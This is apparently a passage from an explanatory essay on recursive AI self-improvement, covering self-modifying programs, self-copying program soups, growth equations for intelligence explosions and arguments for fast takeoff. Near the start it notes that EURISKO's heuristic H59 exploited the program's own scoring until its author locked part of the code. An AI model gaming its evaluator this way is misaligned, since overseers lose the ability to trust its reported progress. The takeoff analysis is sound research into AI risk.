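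Feedback from outside seems to matter more. The compiler receives none and stops after one gain. The three most recent systems run tests in every round, and most of their ideas come from a language model that people trained beforehand. The Gödel machine is a partial exception, because it could in principle gain a lot just by working out what its axioms imply.

Nearly every case has a fixed evaluator. EURISKO could change its own scoring until one of its heuristics, H59, exploited this and Lenat made part of the program unmodifiable. A Gödel machine can replace its evaluator, but only after proving that the replacement is better by the current evaluator's standard.

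STOP is the only case in which the same code led to improvement in some runs and decline in others. A gradual rise in the share of good rewrites is enough to explain this apparent threshold. Other writers have proposed a stronger kind of threshold, in which small programs stall because they lack some particular capacity.

### Hall and the bootstrap fallacy

In *Self-improving AI* (2007), the computer scientist John Storrs Hall examined a common view among AI researchers that it is a mistake, which they called the "bootstrap fallacy", to expect a machine to improve itself without limit. Their evidence was half a century of learning programs that had stopped improving, including AM and EURISKO. Hall agreed that the view was right about many particular programs and asked whether it was right about all possible ones.

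Computing has a threshold. A pocket calculator with four operations will never play chess, however long it runs. Adding a few abilities, such as storing results and using them to choose the next step, makes it universal, which means that with enough time and memory it can compute anything that any other computer can. Better hardware then makes it faster but doesn't extend what it can compute. Hall suggested that learning might have a similar threshold, above which a program can improve itself indefinitely and below which it would eventually stall.

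Hall estimated that ten years of hardware progress would let a human-level AI take a college course in ten minutes, but the faster AI might still run into the same ceiling as before. A machine that can build its own equal also can't necessarily build something better.

Hall considered several arguments that no such level exists. Chimpanzees learn, but they will never build a chimpanzee-level AI. Individual people don't improve exponentially either. In general, fast learners are fast because they favour certain kinds of answer, which makes other kinds harder for them to find.

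Evolution, however, also searches and builds on what it finds, and it did not stall at single-celled life, even though the analogy with AM suggests it should have. Hall found the argument from science most convincing. Each scientist has a limited memory and lifespan, but the scientific community has no obvious limit on what it can learn, and it has repeatedly replaced its own basic ideas. If people can build a machine as capable as a scientist, they can run many such machines as a community. Hall concluded that universal learning is possible and that science is an example.

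Hall argues from one example and offers no formal proof. Science has kept advancing for centuries with more and more scientists, instruments and money, so its record doesn't show whether a fixed group of researchers could keep up the pace. No finite record can show that improvement has no limit. It would be evidence against the hypothesis if a large community of AI systems, each as capable as a human scientist and equally free to run experiments, stalled on problems that human scientists went on to solve. A system that kept improving long after people had stopped contributing would be evidence against the opposite view.

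Hall expected any takeoff to be slower than many feared, because it would need a community of AI systems at the level of research scientists. He also predicted that the first human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". That second prediction now looks wrong, since programming is among the things that language models do best.

The small programs don't lack ordinary computational universality, since EURISKO was written in Lisp and STOP in Python, and both languages are universal. Universality also doesn't guarantee other abilities. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) proves this for cellular automata, which are grids of cells in which each cell's next state depends on its own state and its neighbours' states.

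Cotler and colleagues constructed a one-dimensional automaton in which small computers move along a line. Each can perform any computation, but it halts if it comes close to another or enters cells that another has marked. Because the computers can't pass information to one another, nothing in this automaton can reproduce itself in more than a trivial sense. By contrast, an automaton that can simulate every other automaton of the same dimension always supports self-reproduction. They prove that universal self-reproducing systems lie strictly between the level where a system can perform any computation and the level where it can simulate every automaton of its dimension. This weakens the analogy, because even in computing there is no single level above which every ability follows, but it doesn't refute Hall.

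### Von Neumann's critical size

The mathematician John von Neumann proposed an earlier threshold in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949. He observed that a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, because it needs a full description of each part as well as instructions for building it. This seems to conflict with his second observation, that living things produce offspring as complicated as themselves and, over many generations, more complicated descendants.

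Von Neumann concluded that machines below a critical size can only make machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can make equally or more complicated ones, in a process that can become "explosive" if "properly arranged". He guessed that the critical size was in the millions of parts, assuming one or two dozen simple kinds of part.

His design for a self-reproducing machine has three components and a tape:

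1. A constructor builds any machine that the tape describes.
2. A copier duplicates any tape without interpreting it.
3. A controller runs the other two and attaches the copied tape to the new machine.

If the tape describes all three components, the result is another complete machine with its own tape. A quine also uses its text twice. The tape can also describe a fourth device that does something else. A random change to that part of the tape may damage the device or improve it, and later generations inherit the change.

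Machines can reproduce themselves, and von Neumann designed a cellular automaton with 29 states per cell in which one does. He didn't prove that a critical size exists. He also described "complication" as "the potentiality to do things" but had no definition of it.

The answer depends heavily on that definition. If we use algorithmic complexity, the threshold is tiny, because Mahoney's two-line counter has descendants more complex than it is. But those descendants can't do anything new, so they are not what von Neumann had in mind. If we count parts, the threshold depends on what counts as a part, and von Neumann warned that choosing parts that are too powerful defines the problem away. According to the university notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, he considered bare self-copying trivial, since crystals do it. He was looking for the minimum needed for evolution towards greater complexity.

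If a machine far below the critical size had descendants that kept gaining abilities, that would count against von Neumann's claim. A large machine that stalled would not refute it, because a defender could always reply that the machine wasn't properly arranged.

The claim also doesn't explain why recent systems slow down. STOP and the Darwin Gödel Machine can write any program, including copies of themselves, so they already have the equivalent of a general constructor. They slow down because better programs are hard to find.

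### The Introspection Threshold Conjecture

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, propose a modern version of von Neumann's threshold. They replace self-reproduction with introspection, a system's ability to simulate its own operation. Their formal program works like this:

1. It reconstructs its own source code, as a quine does.
2. It simulates that code for at most T steps, so the simulation always ends.
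3. An evaluator judges the record of the simulation.
4. A modifier uses the verdict to write the next program, which repeats the process.

The Introspection Threshold Conjecture is that, in this formal model, a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it starts with this structure. Three theorems support parts of the idea:

- Starting from such a program, some finite series of rewrites leads to any program whatever.
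- A finite program that can make any chosen edit to any part of itself must contain a complete description of itself and an interpreter for that description. This assumes that nobody hands the program its own code and that it works out its edits itself.
- No evaluator can correctly decide for every rewrite whether it is an improvement. This follows from Rice's theorem.

The first theorem is about what the program can reach, not what it will find. The proof uses a program that accepts every change and counts through all possible strings until it reaches the right one. For a target of 800 bits, or 100 characters, this takes about 10²⁴¹ rewrites. This program has the introspective structure but is useless as an improver. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the structure doesn't guarantee better performance.

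The second theorem comes closest to the conjecture, but it applies to programs that can edit everything. An agent that can edit only its tools and prompts might still improve for a long time. The assumption that nobody supplies the code also excludes several systems in the table. STOP receives its source code as an input, and the Darwin Gödel Machine reads its own from files. The paper classifies systems that need this help as not fully autonomous, which is reasonable as a definition. But giving a program its own source code is so easy that lacking an internal copy is unlikely to be why it stalls.

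The paper argues that current language models have only "quasi-introspection". They can partly predict their own behaviour and mistakes, but there is no established evidence that they can read or control their own parameters. The paper leaves open whether the threshold is sharp or gradual.

Researchers could test the broader idea by giving otherwise identical agents different amounts of access to their own workings and comparing how their gains develop. If gains lasted only above a certain level of access, that would be good evidence for a threshold. An agent that kept improving its improver for many rounds, without help and without being able to inspect its language model, would be strong evidence against one.

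### Jumps in a simulated landscape

Even without a threshold, a self-improving program might make little progress for a long time and then improve suddenly. *An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model* (niplav, 2020) simulates this with a program that searches for better versions of itself.

The model assumes that algorithms differ greatly in how well they can search, and that a better searcher can examine a larger region of the space of algorithms. It represents that space as a landscape, in which each position is an algorithm and its height is how good that algorithm is. Each step goes as follows:

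1. The program's resources grow by 0.1%, representing outside progress such as better hardware.
2. Its intelligence is its height multiplied by its resources.
3. It moves to a neighbouring position if one is higher.
4. It searches the region around it and moves to the highest point there. The number of positions in this region grows with the square of its intelligence.

A program's intelligence can jump when it first sees a higher hill. In one dimension, a program with intelligence i can see i² positions in each direction. Suppose it starts on a hill of height 20, so it can see 400 positions, and the nearest higher hill, of height 100, is 900 positions away. The program stays where it is for 406 steps while its resources grow by half. Its intelligence then reaches 30, it sees the higher hill, and its intelligence rises to 150 in a single step. It can now see 22,500 positions. If outside growth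 doubles the program's resources every 18 months, the wait lasts about ten months and the jump takes less than a day.

niplav ran the model once on each of 14 landscapes for 2,048 steps. Nine runs had at least one jump after the first step: four had one, four had two and one had three. One jump multiplied the program's intelligence by about 16. Later and larger jumps seemed more common in larger landscapes, although 14 runs are too few to be sure.

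The four smallest landscapes had no such jumps, probably because the program could see the whole landscape almost immediately. Heights went up to roughly 256, and a program with intelligence 256 can see 65,536 positions in each direction, enough to cover even the largest of the four, which had 65,537 positions.

The jumps depend on the shape of the landscape. Suppose instead that height increases by 1 with every doubling of the distance from the left edge. At position 1,024 the height is 10, and the program can search 100 positions ahead, where the height is 10.13. Ignoring outside growth, that is a gain of 1.3%. At position 1,048,576 the height is 20, and the program can search 400 positions ahead, but the gain is only 0.003%. The search rule is the same, but the gains shrink and there are no jumps.

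The program also benefits a lot from the assumption that searching 22,500 positions takes one step, the same as searching 400. If every position took a fixed amount of computing time, the more intelligent program would need to work 56 times as fast to finish its search in the same time.

niplav generated the landscapes with a method designed to draw realistic mountains, and acknowledges that real algorithms are probably distributed very differently, with most of them useless and a few extremely good. The simulation therefore illustrates how sudden jumps could happen, but it isn't evidence about how likely they are.

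### Self-copying programs in a random soup

Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, observed a sudden change that nobody had drawn into a landscape. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each consisting of 64 random bytes. The programs were in a simple language called BFF, in which only 10 of the 256 possible bytes are instructions. In each epoch, the computer:

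1. joined programs together in random pairs
2. ran each pair as one program, which could overwrite any part of itself
3. split the pair and returned both halves to the soup.

The computer also changed a few bytes at random. There was no score or goal. For a long time very little happened, but then in some runs a program appeared that copied itself over its partner, and its copies filled the soup.

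| Type of run, 1,000 of each | Length in epochs | Runs with a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16,000 | 40% |
| No random changes, fixed sequence of pairings | 16,000 | About 50% |
| Standard, but short | 128 | 0.3% |
| Short, with one hand-written self-copier added | 128 | 22% |

The last row shows that having a self-copier isn't enough for it to spread. Half the time it is the second program in its pair, and the first may destroy it before it can make a copy. To spread, it needs to leave more than one surviving copy on average, and even then it may die out early by chance.

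Once a self-copier is established, it spreads quickly. If every copy made another in each epoch, one program would become 65,536, or half the soup, in 16 epochs. The speed also depends on which programs can meet. In another experiment, the researchers arranged 32,400 programs in a 240-by-135 grid, where each could interact only with programs up to two cells away. Copies need at least 120 epochs to cross the longer side of this grid.

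The researchers concluded that self-copiers arise mostly because programs modify themselves and one another. Two years later, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), a team including some of the same people, found in *BFF* that such interaction isn't an especially good way to search for self-copiers. They built a detector for self-copiers, so they no longer had to wait for one to take over. Using a slightly different version of the language, they measured the average number of programs they had to test to find the first one.

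| Where the programs came from | Programs tested |
|---|---|
| The interacting soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, in the proportions that the soup writes | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the number 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The number 64 helps because it is the distance between the starts of a program and its partner. Uniform random guessing did worse than the soup, but guessing with a simple adjustment did much better. Interaction was still essential for a takeover, because a program can't spread if it never interacts with another.

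Whether a self-copier appears at all depends partly on how short it can be. In a version of the language Forth, a single byte can copy itself, and self-copiers took over almost every run within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, the shortest self-copier the researchers could write was 60 bytes long. They designed a variant that needed only 25 bytes, but no self-copier appeared in either language, even after billions of executions. A particular string of 25 bytes turns up about once in 10⁶⁰ random tries. When the researchers put in a self-copier by hand, it often took over quickly.

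Evolution continues after the first self-copier takes over. In one BFF run, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues traced the first self-copier to epoch 2,355. Zeros then spread through the soup, and a new family of self-copiers replaced the first. The researchers also ran programs for the Z80, a real processor, on a grid. The first self-copiers wrote a couple of bytes at a time, and several kinds coexisted. Later, programs that used the Z80's instructions for copying whole blocks of memory usually replaced them.

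The Z80 programs therefore became better at copying, which is how they produce their successors, so this is recursive improvement in a narrow sense. But the explosion is in the number of copies, and it stops when the soup is full. The researchers don't report that the programs became better at anything other than surviving and spreading. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) notes that the programs are also limited by the fixed interpreter that runs them. They can't add an instruction to their own language, however long the soup evolves.

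## When a feedback loop accelerates: the mathematics

An equation can show what the accelerating growth missing from the seven small systems would look like, and how strong the feedback must be to produce it. The usual one is

dA/dt = kA^p,

where A is capability, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and k is a positive constant that sets the pace. The growth exponent, p, describes how much existing capability speeds up further improvement. If p is 0, it makes no difference. If p is 1, doubling A doubles the speed, and if p is 2, doubling A quadruples it.

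### Below, at and above 1

Here is how A grows from a starting value of 1, with k = 1 and time in years:

| Years | p = 0 | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 1.99 | 2.99 | 3.98 | 7.3 | 40,000 |

Growth is exponential when p is exactly 1 and slower than exponential when p is below 1. When p is above 1, A reaches infinity at a definite time, which is 2 years in the last column. If A₀ is the starting capability, that time is

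t* = 1 / ((p − 1) k A₀^(p−1)).

Each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before, which is 41% longer when p = 0.5 but 29% shorter when p = 1.5. In the second case, the doublings take 0.59 years, 0.41 years, 0.29 years and so on, and infinitely many of them take 2 years in total.

The exponent doesn't have to be large. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) found that an exponent of 1.1 leads to infinity after 10 years and an exponent of 1.01 after 100. The exponent can also come from ordinary effects. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) supposed that the speed of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to the world's knowledge. Total computing power is then proportional to the square of knowledge. If computers produce new knowledge in proportion to their total power, the exponent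 p is 2.

### Why nobody takes the infinity literally

Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. Solomonoff (1985) noted in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* that infinities like this one usually mean the equations stop being valid as the date approaches. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects A to become infinite.

The equation can still be a good description up to that point. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, mentions several researchers who fitted world population growth to a curve that becomes infinite at a particular date. One explanation was that more people make more inventions, which allow the world to support more people. The population has not followed the curve since about 1970, but the curve did describe a long period of accelerating growth.

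Some economists reject any model in which p is above 1, because knowledge would become infinite in a finite time, which is impossible. Sandberg objects that this is a reason to reject the model only if the model has to hold forever.

The simplest way to add a ceiling, K, to exponential growth is

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K).

When A is 1% of K, it grows only 1% more slowly than an exponential. When A is half of K, it grows at half the exponential rate, and as A approaches K the growth stops, producing an S-curve. Growth with p above 1 could level off in a similar way. The equation might then be accurate for only a short time, but capability could increase enormously during that time. In the table above, A rises a hundredfold in about 33 days, between 1.9 and 1.99 years.

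### Where the exponent comes from

If AI systems do all the AI research, better software means more researchers, but improvements become harder to find. Eth and Davidson (2025) illustrate this in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. The number of chips is fixed, so each doubling of the software's efficiency doubles the number of copies of the AI they can run. Each doubling also takes more papers than the last.

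| Doubling | Copies at work | Papers needed, if they triple | Time | Papers needed, if they grow by half | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |

If the number of papers needed triples each time, progress slows down. If it grows by half each time, progress speeds up and reaches infinity after 8 months. The dividing line is a factor of 2, because the number of copies doubles each time.

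The economist Charles Jones published a more general equation in 1995, for technology as a whole:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β).

Applied to AI, A is the efficiency of the software, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant.

- **λ** allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 2^0.6, or 1.5, times as fast, because some of them do the same work or get in one another's way.
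- **β** allows for ideas becoming harder to find. If β is 0.5, then by the time the software is four times as good, the same researchers improve it at half the percentage rate.

With a fixed number of human researchers, p is 1 − β. That is below 1, so growth is slower than exponential. But if AI systems do the research, their number depends on the software. With a fixed amount of computing power, C, we can write L = CA. Then

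dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β).

This is the original equation, with k = δC^λ and

p = 1 + λ − β.

So p is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, that is, when λ/β is above 1. This ratio is the research return, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. To see why, suppose that the number of researchers, L, and software efficiency, A, both grow at constant percentage rates. By Jones's equation, A grows at the rate δL^λ/A^β. This rate can stay constant only if A^β grows in step with L^λ, so A doubles λ/β times for each doubling of L. When L grows at a constant percentage rate, cumulative research effort doubles as often as L does.

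For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, then r is 1.2 and p is 1.1. Each doubling of software efficiency takes about 7% less time than the last. This counts as explosive growth, but efficiency has to increase a thousandfold before the doubling time halves.

Ord uses the letter r for the growth exponent, whereas Eth and Davidson use it for the research return. Both quantities have a threshold of 1, so confusion between them is easy to miss, but the same value of r can mean very different speeds. With a research return of 3 and no duplicated effort, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, compared with 25% for a growth exponent of 3.

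Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and more researchers would have to share it. To account for this, Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, multiply λ by a number α below 1. With their median values of 0.6 for λ and 0.5 for α, thirty times as many researchers would make progress only 30^0.3 ≈ 2.8 times as fast. The research return becomes αλ/β, so the threshold is harder to pass.

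Ord points out that a model in which A is efficiency describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. A million copies of a mediocre researcher might never do what one brilliant researcher could. Eth and Davidson partly address this by converting improvements in ability into an equivalent number of extra copies. An improvement counts as one doubling if it raises research output as much as doubling the number of copies would.

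The feedback can also pass through several organisations. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, asks how much further improvement each improvement leads to, after allowing for rising difficulty. Suppose 1 unit of improvement at either of two laboratories leads to 0.7 units of further improvement at the same laboratory and 0.4 at the other. Neither laboratory could sustain the process alone, but together they produce 1.1 units for every 1, so each round of improvement is larger than the last. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* derives a general condition for explosive growth in a network of research fields, and includes an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research.

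### Faster than exponential but never infinite

If growth follows a power of A, it reaches infinity whenever it is faster than exponential. Ord shows that this isn't true of other formulas. Suppose that dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any positive function. A small rise in capability, dA, takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time needed to reach infinity is

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity.

If f(A) is A² and A starts at 1, A becomes infinite after 1 year. If f(A) is A, growth is exponential and the integral is infinite, so A never becomes infinite. The integral is also infinite for A log A, even though A then grows faster than exponentially. In this case the logarithm of A grows exponentially, so A is squared at regular intervals. Starting from 10, it reaches 100, then 10,000, then 100 million, with each step taking about eight months.

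Ord gives an example of how this could happen. If there are A AI researchers, and each becomes slightly more productive as the others share their results, each one's contribution might be proportional to log A, and the total to A log A. The futurist Ray Kurzweil also preferred this formula, because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

The range of such formulas is narrow. Moravec found that squaring the logarithm is enough to make growth infinite again. Ord acknowledges that duplicated effort or harder ideas could easily make growth too slow to stay in this range. But these equations treat improvement as continuous, and Ord's main result comes from dropping that assumption.

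### Rounds that take time

In a continuous equation, each gain speeds up the next one immediately, but in a real improvement loop the next gain comes only with the next round. The speed of improvement therefore also depends on the generation time, which is the length of a round.

Suppose that each round takes a year and adds A² to A. Starting from 1, the values are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. The continuous version would reach infinity at the end of the first year, but this one never does, because only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date and each adds a finite amount. The same is true whenever rounds have a minimum length, however large the gains are.

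For rounds of varying length, let Tₙ be the length of round n and let ΔAₙ be the gain it brings. Ord's theorem is that A reaches infinity in a finite time if and only if

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite.

If the lengths of the rounds have an infinite sum, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date. If the gains in A have a finite sum, A never passes a certain level. But if the lengths have a finite sum and the gains have an infinite sum, infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time, and together they take A past every level.

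Shrinking rounds can take A to infinity in a finite time only if their lengths have a finite sum. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on keep getting shorter, but their sum is infinite. If the rounds instead last 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 of a year and so on, they add up to one year. The gains then don't need to grow, because adding 1 to A in every round would take it to infinity by the end of the year.

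The doubling time keeps falling towards zero while the generation time stays at one year. When A goes from 1,806 to 3,263,442, for example, it doubles almost 11 times in a single round.

The theorem is a poor guide to how much happens in a human lifetime, as two of Ord's examples show if we measure time in years:

- Round n takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A has 620 digits after four rounds, or about two years, but it never reaches infinity.
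- Round n takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds 1/n to A. This does reach infinity, after about 100 years, but in the first 50 years A rises by only about 69.

Burtsev's model also includes a delay before an improvement speeds up research. If each improvement produces R times as much improvement in the next cycle, and a cycle takes τ years, the effect grows at a rate of at most ln(R)/τ per year. With R = 2 and a six-month cycle, the effect can at most quadruple in a year. More researchers or computing power could bring growth closer to this limit but not past it, unless they also shortened the cycle.

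### Solomonoff's four years

Solomonoff described a loop in which the rounds do get shorter. In Ord's simplified version, computing speed doubles every two years at first. AI systems then take over the work of making computers faster. Once computers have doubled in speed, these systems think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

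In Solomonoff's original model, the cost of computing initially halves every four years. If annual spending is enough to buy, at the starting price, as much research capacity as all human computer scientists provide, research capacity becomes infinite after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21 and a half. Cutting spending by 99% therefore delays this point by only about 17 years. Solomonoff didn't expect infinite growth in reality, but thought the research community could grow at least a hundredfold in the 11-year case.

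Now suppose that no doubling can take less than a month, perhaps because factories need that long to make new chips. The first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, or 46.5 months in total. The sixth would take about three weeks, but the limit makes it take a month. From then on, growth is exponential, with one doubling a month.

The result depends heavily on the floor:

| Shortest possible doubling | Computing speed after five years, compared with the start |
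|---|---|
| Two years (no acceleration) | 4 times |
| One year | 16 times |
| Six months | 64 times |
| One month | 262,144 times |
| No limit | Infinite after four years |

If each doubling of speed takes at least one month, computers can't become infinitely fast, but they can still become about 4,000 times as fast every year. A six-month minimum limits the yearly increase to a factor of four.

Ord thinks a minimum generation time is very likely. An agent can rewrite its scaffold in seconds, but a better way of training models takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. The shortest loops affect only a small part of AI development, so they would probably run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changed. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

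A larger workforce might not remove the floor. In Jones's equation, enough researchers can make progress as fast as we like if λ is a constant above 0. Trammell (2026) considers this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test the improvements, probably several times over.

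Trammell therefore adds another factor for how well a project can divide work among many researchers and combine their results. If this ability improves as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual conclusions hold. If it improves somewhat more slowly, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely. Trammell suggests measuring this ability by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time.

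### Ceilings

Capability may also have a ceiling, which could be lower than the limits of intelligence. Ord lists several lower ceilings, including the best that neural networks can do, the best that silicon chips can run and the most that can be learned from the available data. An explosion could therefore end with a system that is far from all-knowing.

Davidson and Houlden include a ceiling by lowering the research return, r, by the same amount with each doubling of software efficiency, so that it reaches zero at the ceiling. Suppose r starts at 1.2, their median estimate, and the ceiling is 36 doublings away. Then r falls by 1/30 with each doubling and reaches 1 after six. Progress speeds up until the software is 64 times as efficient, then slows over the remaining 30 doublings. They warn that this way of lowering r is very specific and could be too optimistic or too pessimistic.

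If generation time has a minimum and capability has a maximum, growth could go through four phases. It would begin as an exponential at the pace of human research, then speed up as AI shortened each generation. Once generations could get no shorter, growth would settle into a much faster exponential, then level off as capability neared its maximum.

### The choice of scale

All these equations treat A as a number, but there is no agreed way to measure intelligence. Even people who agree on which systems are better can choose different scales. Elo ratings in chess, for example, are based on the logarithm of a player's strength. A program that gains 100 points a year improves linearly on this scale, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent multiply by about 1.8 every year, which is exponential growth.

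Whether A grows faster than exponentially therefore depends on the scale used to measure it. The choice of scale matters much less for whether A reaches infinity, because if A becomes infinite on some date, so does log A.

However, some scales can reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. Suppose we measure an AI system by the average number of tasks it completes between mistakes. If this average goes from 10 to 100 to 1,000, the share of tasks it gets right goes from about 90% to 99% to 99.9%. If the average becomes infinite, the system makes no mistakes on tasks of that kind. Ord argues that METR's time horizon, a measure based on how long a task an AI system can complete, has a similar weakness. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the benchmark, but the system might still lack creativity or learn slowly from experience.

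The opposite problem arises with test scores that stop at 100%, since on such a scale even an explosion would look like an S-curve.

### Why local data can't settle the question

Suppose that capability, A, grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. This is faster than exponential growth, and under the standard equation it would imply that p is above 1 and that A becomes infinite in a finite time. But if the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, A grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and never becomes infinite.

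The outcome is hard to predict because it depends on the whole curve, including the part nobody has seen. Suppose two systems both follow dA/dt = A² until A reaches 1,000, after which one continues and the other switches to dA/dt = 1,000A. Only the first reaches infinity in finite time, but nobody could tell them apart from measurements taken while A was below 1,000.

Small errors in the exponent also matter. Suppose that three systems start at A = 1, with k = 1 and exponents of 0.99, 1 and 1.01. After ten years, A is about 13,800, 22,000 and 37,600 respectively. The highest value is less than three times the lowest, and measurements of AI capability are rough enough to hide such a difference. However, only the system with an exponent of 1.01 would reach infinity in a finite time.

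A long record of growth can fit more than one description. According to Sandberg, Hanson found that a few successive periods of exponential growth fitted the history of world output better than a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The fitted doubling times were 224,000 years for hunting, 909 years for farming and 6.3 years for industry.

Fast progress does not by itself show that a loop is reinforcing itself. Conversely, Burtsev points out that a loop that has just passed the threshold may amplify improvements so slowly at first that it looks like ordinary progress.

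Local measurements are still some evidence. Ord would count an exponent above 1 in favour of an explosion and one below 1 against it, but would also want to know how the exponent is changing, and how quickly and how far generation times can fall.

### Ten times as fast

AI could become dangerous without any of this acceleration. Ord considers a simple case in which AI makes research ten times as fast and the speed-up never grows. If capability would have followed A(t) with human researchers alone, it now follows A(10t). The curve keeps its shape, and goes to infinity in finite time only if it would have done so anyway, but each year brings what would have been a decade of progress. If a government took three years to pass a law on AI, the field would meanwhile have made thirty years of progress at the old rate.

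## The argument for fast takeoff, premise by premise

Good's argument left two gaps. It didn't show that each machine could improve on the one before, or how quickly this would happen. The case for a fast takeoff tries to fill both. At its strongest, it has four premises:

1. Somebody will build an AI system that can improve its own improver.
2. Each gain makes the next at least as easy. If raising capability by 10% takes a month, the improved system can raise it by another 10% in a month or less.
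3. Nothing outside the loop, such as the time it takes to build a chip factory, sets its pace.
4. The loop closes abruptly, without years in which AI does only part of the research.

If nobody builds such a system, there is no loop. If improvements become harder to find faster than the system gets better at finding them, the loop slows down. If the loop has to wait for factories, it runs at their pace. And if AI takes over research gradually, society has years of warning.

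Much of the argument comes from Yudkowsky's *Hard takeoff* (2008) and from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Yudkowsky expected the rise to take weeks or hours. He defended this view against Hanson in late 2008, in blog posts that now make up most of a book by the two of them.

### Bostrom's ratio

Bostrom put the question of speed into one formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

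Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system more intelligent.

Some of the effort comes from people and some from the system itself. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, writes this as

dI/dt = (αI + β) / R,

where I is the system's intelligence, αI is its own effort, β is everyone else's and R is recalcitrance. Suppose α is 1 and β is 10. When I is 1, people do 91% of the work. When I is 10 they do half, and when I is 100 the system does 91%. If R stays constant, growth is exponential.

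Benthall then lets recalcitrance rise in proportion to intelligence as well. A system that is ten times as intelligent puts in about ten times the effort, but each step is about ten times as hard, so it improves no faster than before. Its intelligence therefore grows linearly instead of exploding.

Both cases fit the growth equation dI/dt = kI^p. If optimisation power grows as I^a and recalcitrance as I^b, then p = a − b. The ratio of optimisation power to recalcitrance therefore restates the disagreement about whether gains get harder, without settling it. According to MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, Bostrom said his equations were "intended for illustration only". One of them reaches infinity after 18 months, and he noted that its assumptions would fail as the system approached the physical limits of information processing, if not sooner.

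One of Bostrom's reasons to expect low recalcitrance was that a human-level AI that could read very quickly would learn a great deal once it had internet access. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* asked why such a system wouldn't already have read most of the internet before reaching human level. Language models developed in roughly this way, learning from huge amounts of online text while they were still far less capable than people. Another commenter added that unused text and hardware provide one-off gains in any case. A fast takeoff would therefore depend on optimisation power growing enormously.

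### Can a trained network improve itself?

A weak form of the first premise is already true, since AI systems help develop AI. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) avoids the term "recursive self-improvement" because people define it so differently, and instead examines whether this feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration".

In the 2000s, Yudkowsky had in mind a seed AI, which he defined as an AI "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement" (quoted in Lambert, 2026, *Lossy self-improvement*). Such a program could read its own source code, detect an inefficient method of storing memories, write a better one and start using it at once.

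Today's AI systems work differently. A language model's abilities are in billions of numbers that training has adjusted and nobody wrote by hand, so no line of code contains its way of remembering things. A commenter on *Hard takeoff* anticipated this in 2008, suggesting that a working AI's code would probably be small and already well optimised. The commenter expected its mind to consist mostly of a vast number of coefficients and connections, as in a neural network, which the AI might be almost unable to reorganise.

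However, an AI doesn't have to edit those numbers directly, and people don't either. People edit the network's training code, design and choice of data, all of which an AI can read and change. The trained numbers are more like the machine code a compiler produces, which programmers normally improve by editing the source and compiling it again. Autoresearch already does the equivalent for a small model. Another commenter on *Hard takeoff* observed that if an AI can write a better AI, it makes no difference whether it calls the result "self".

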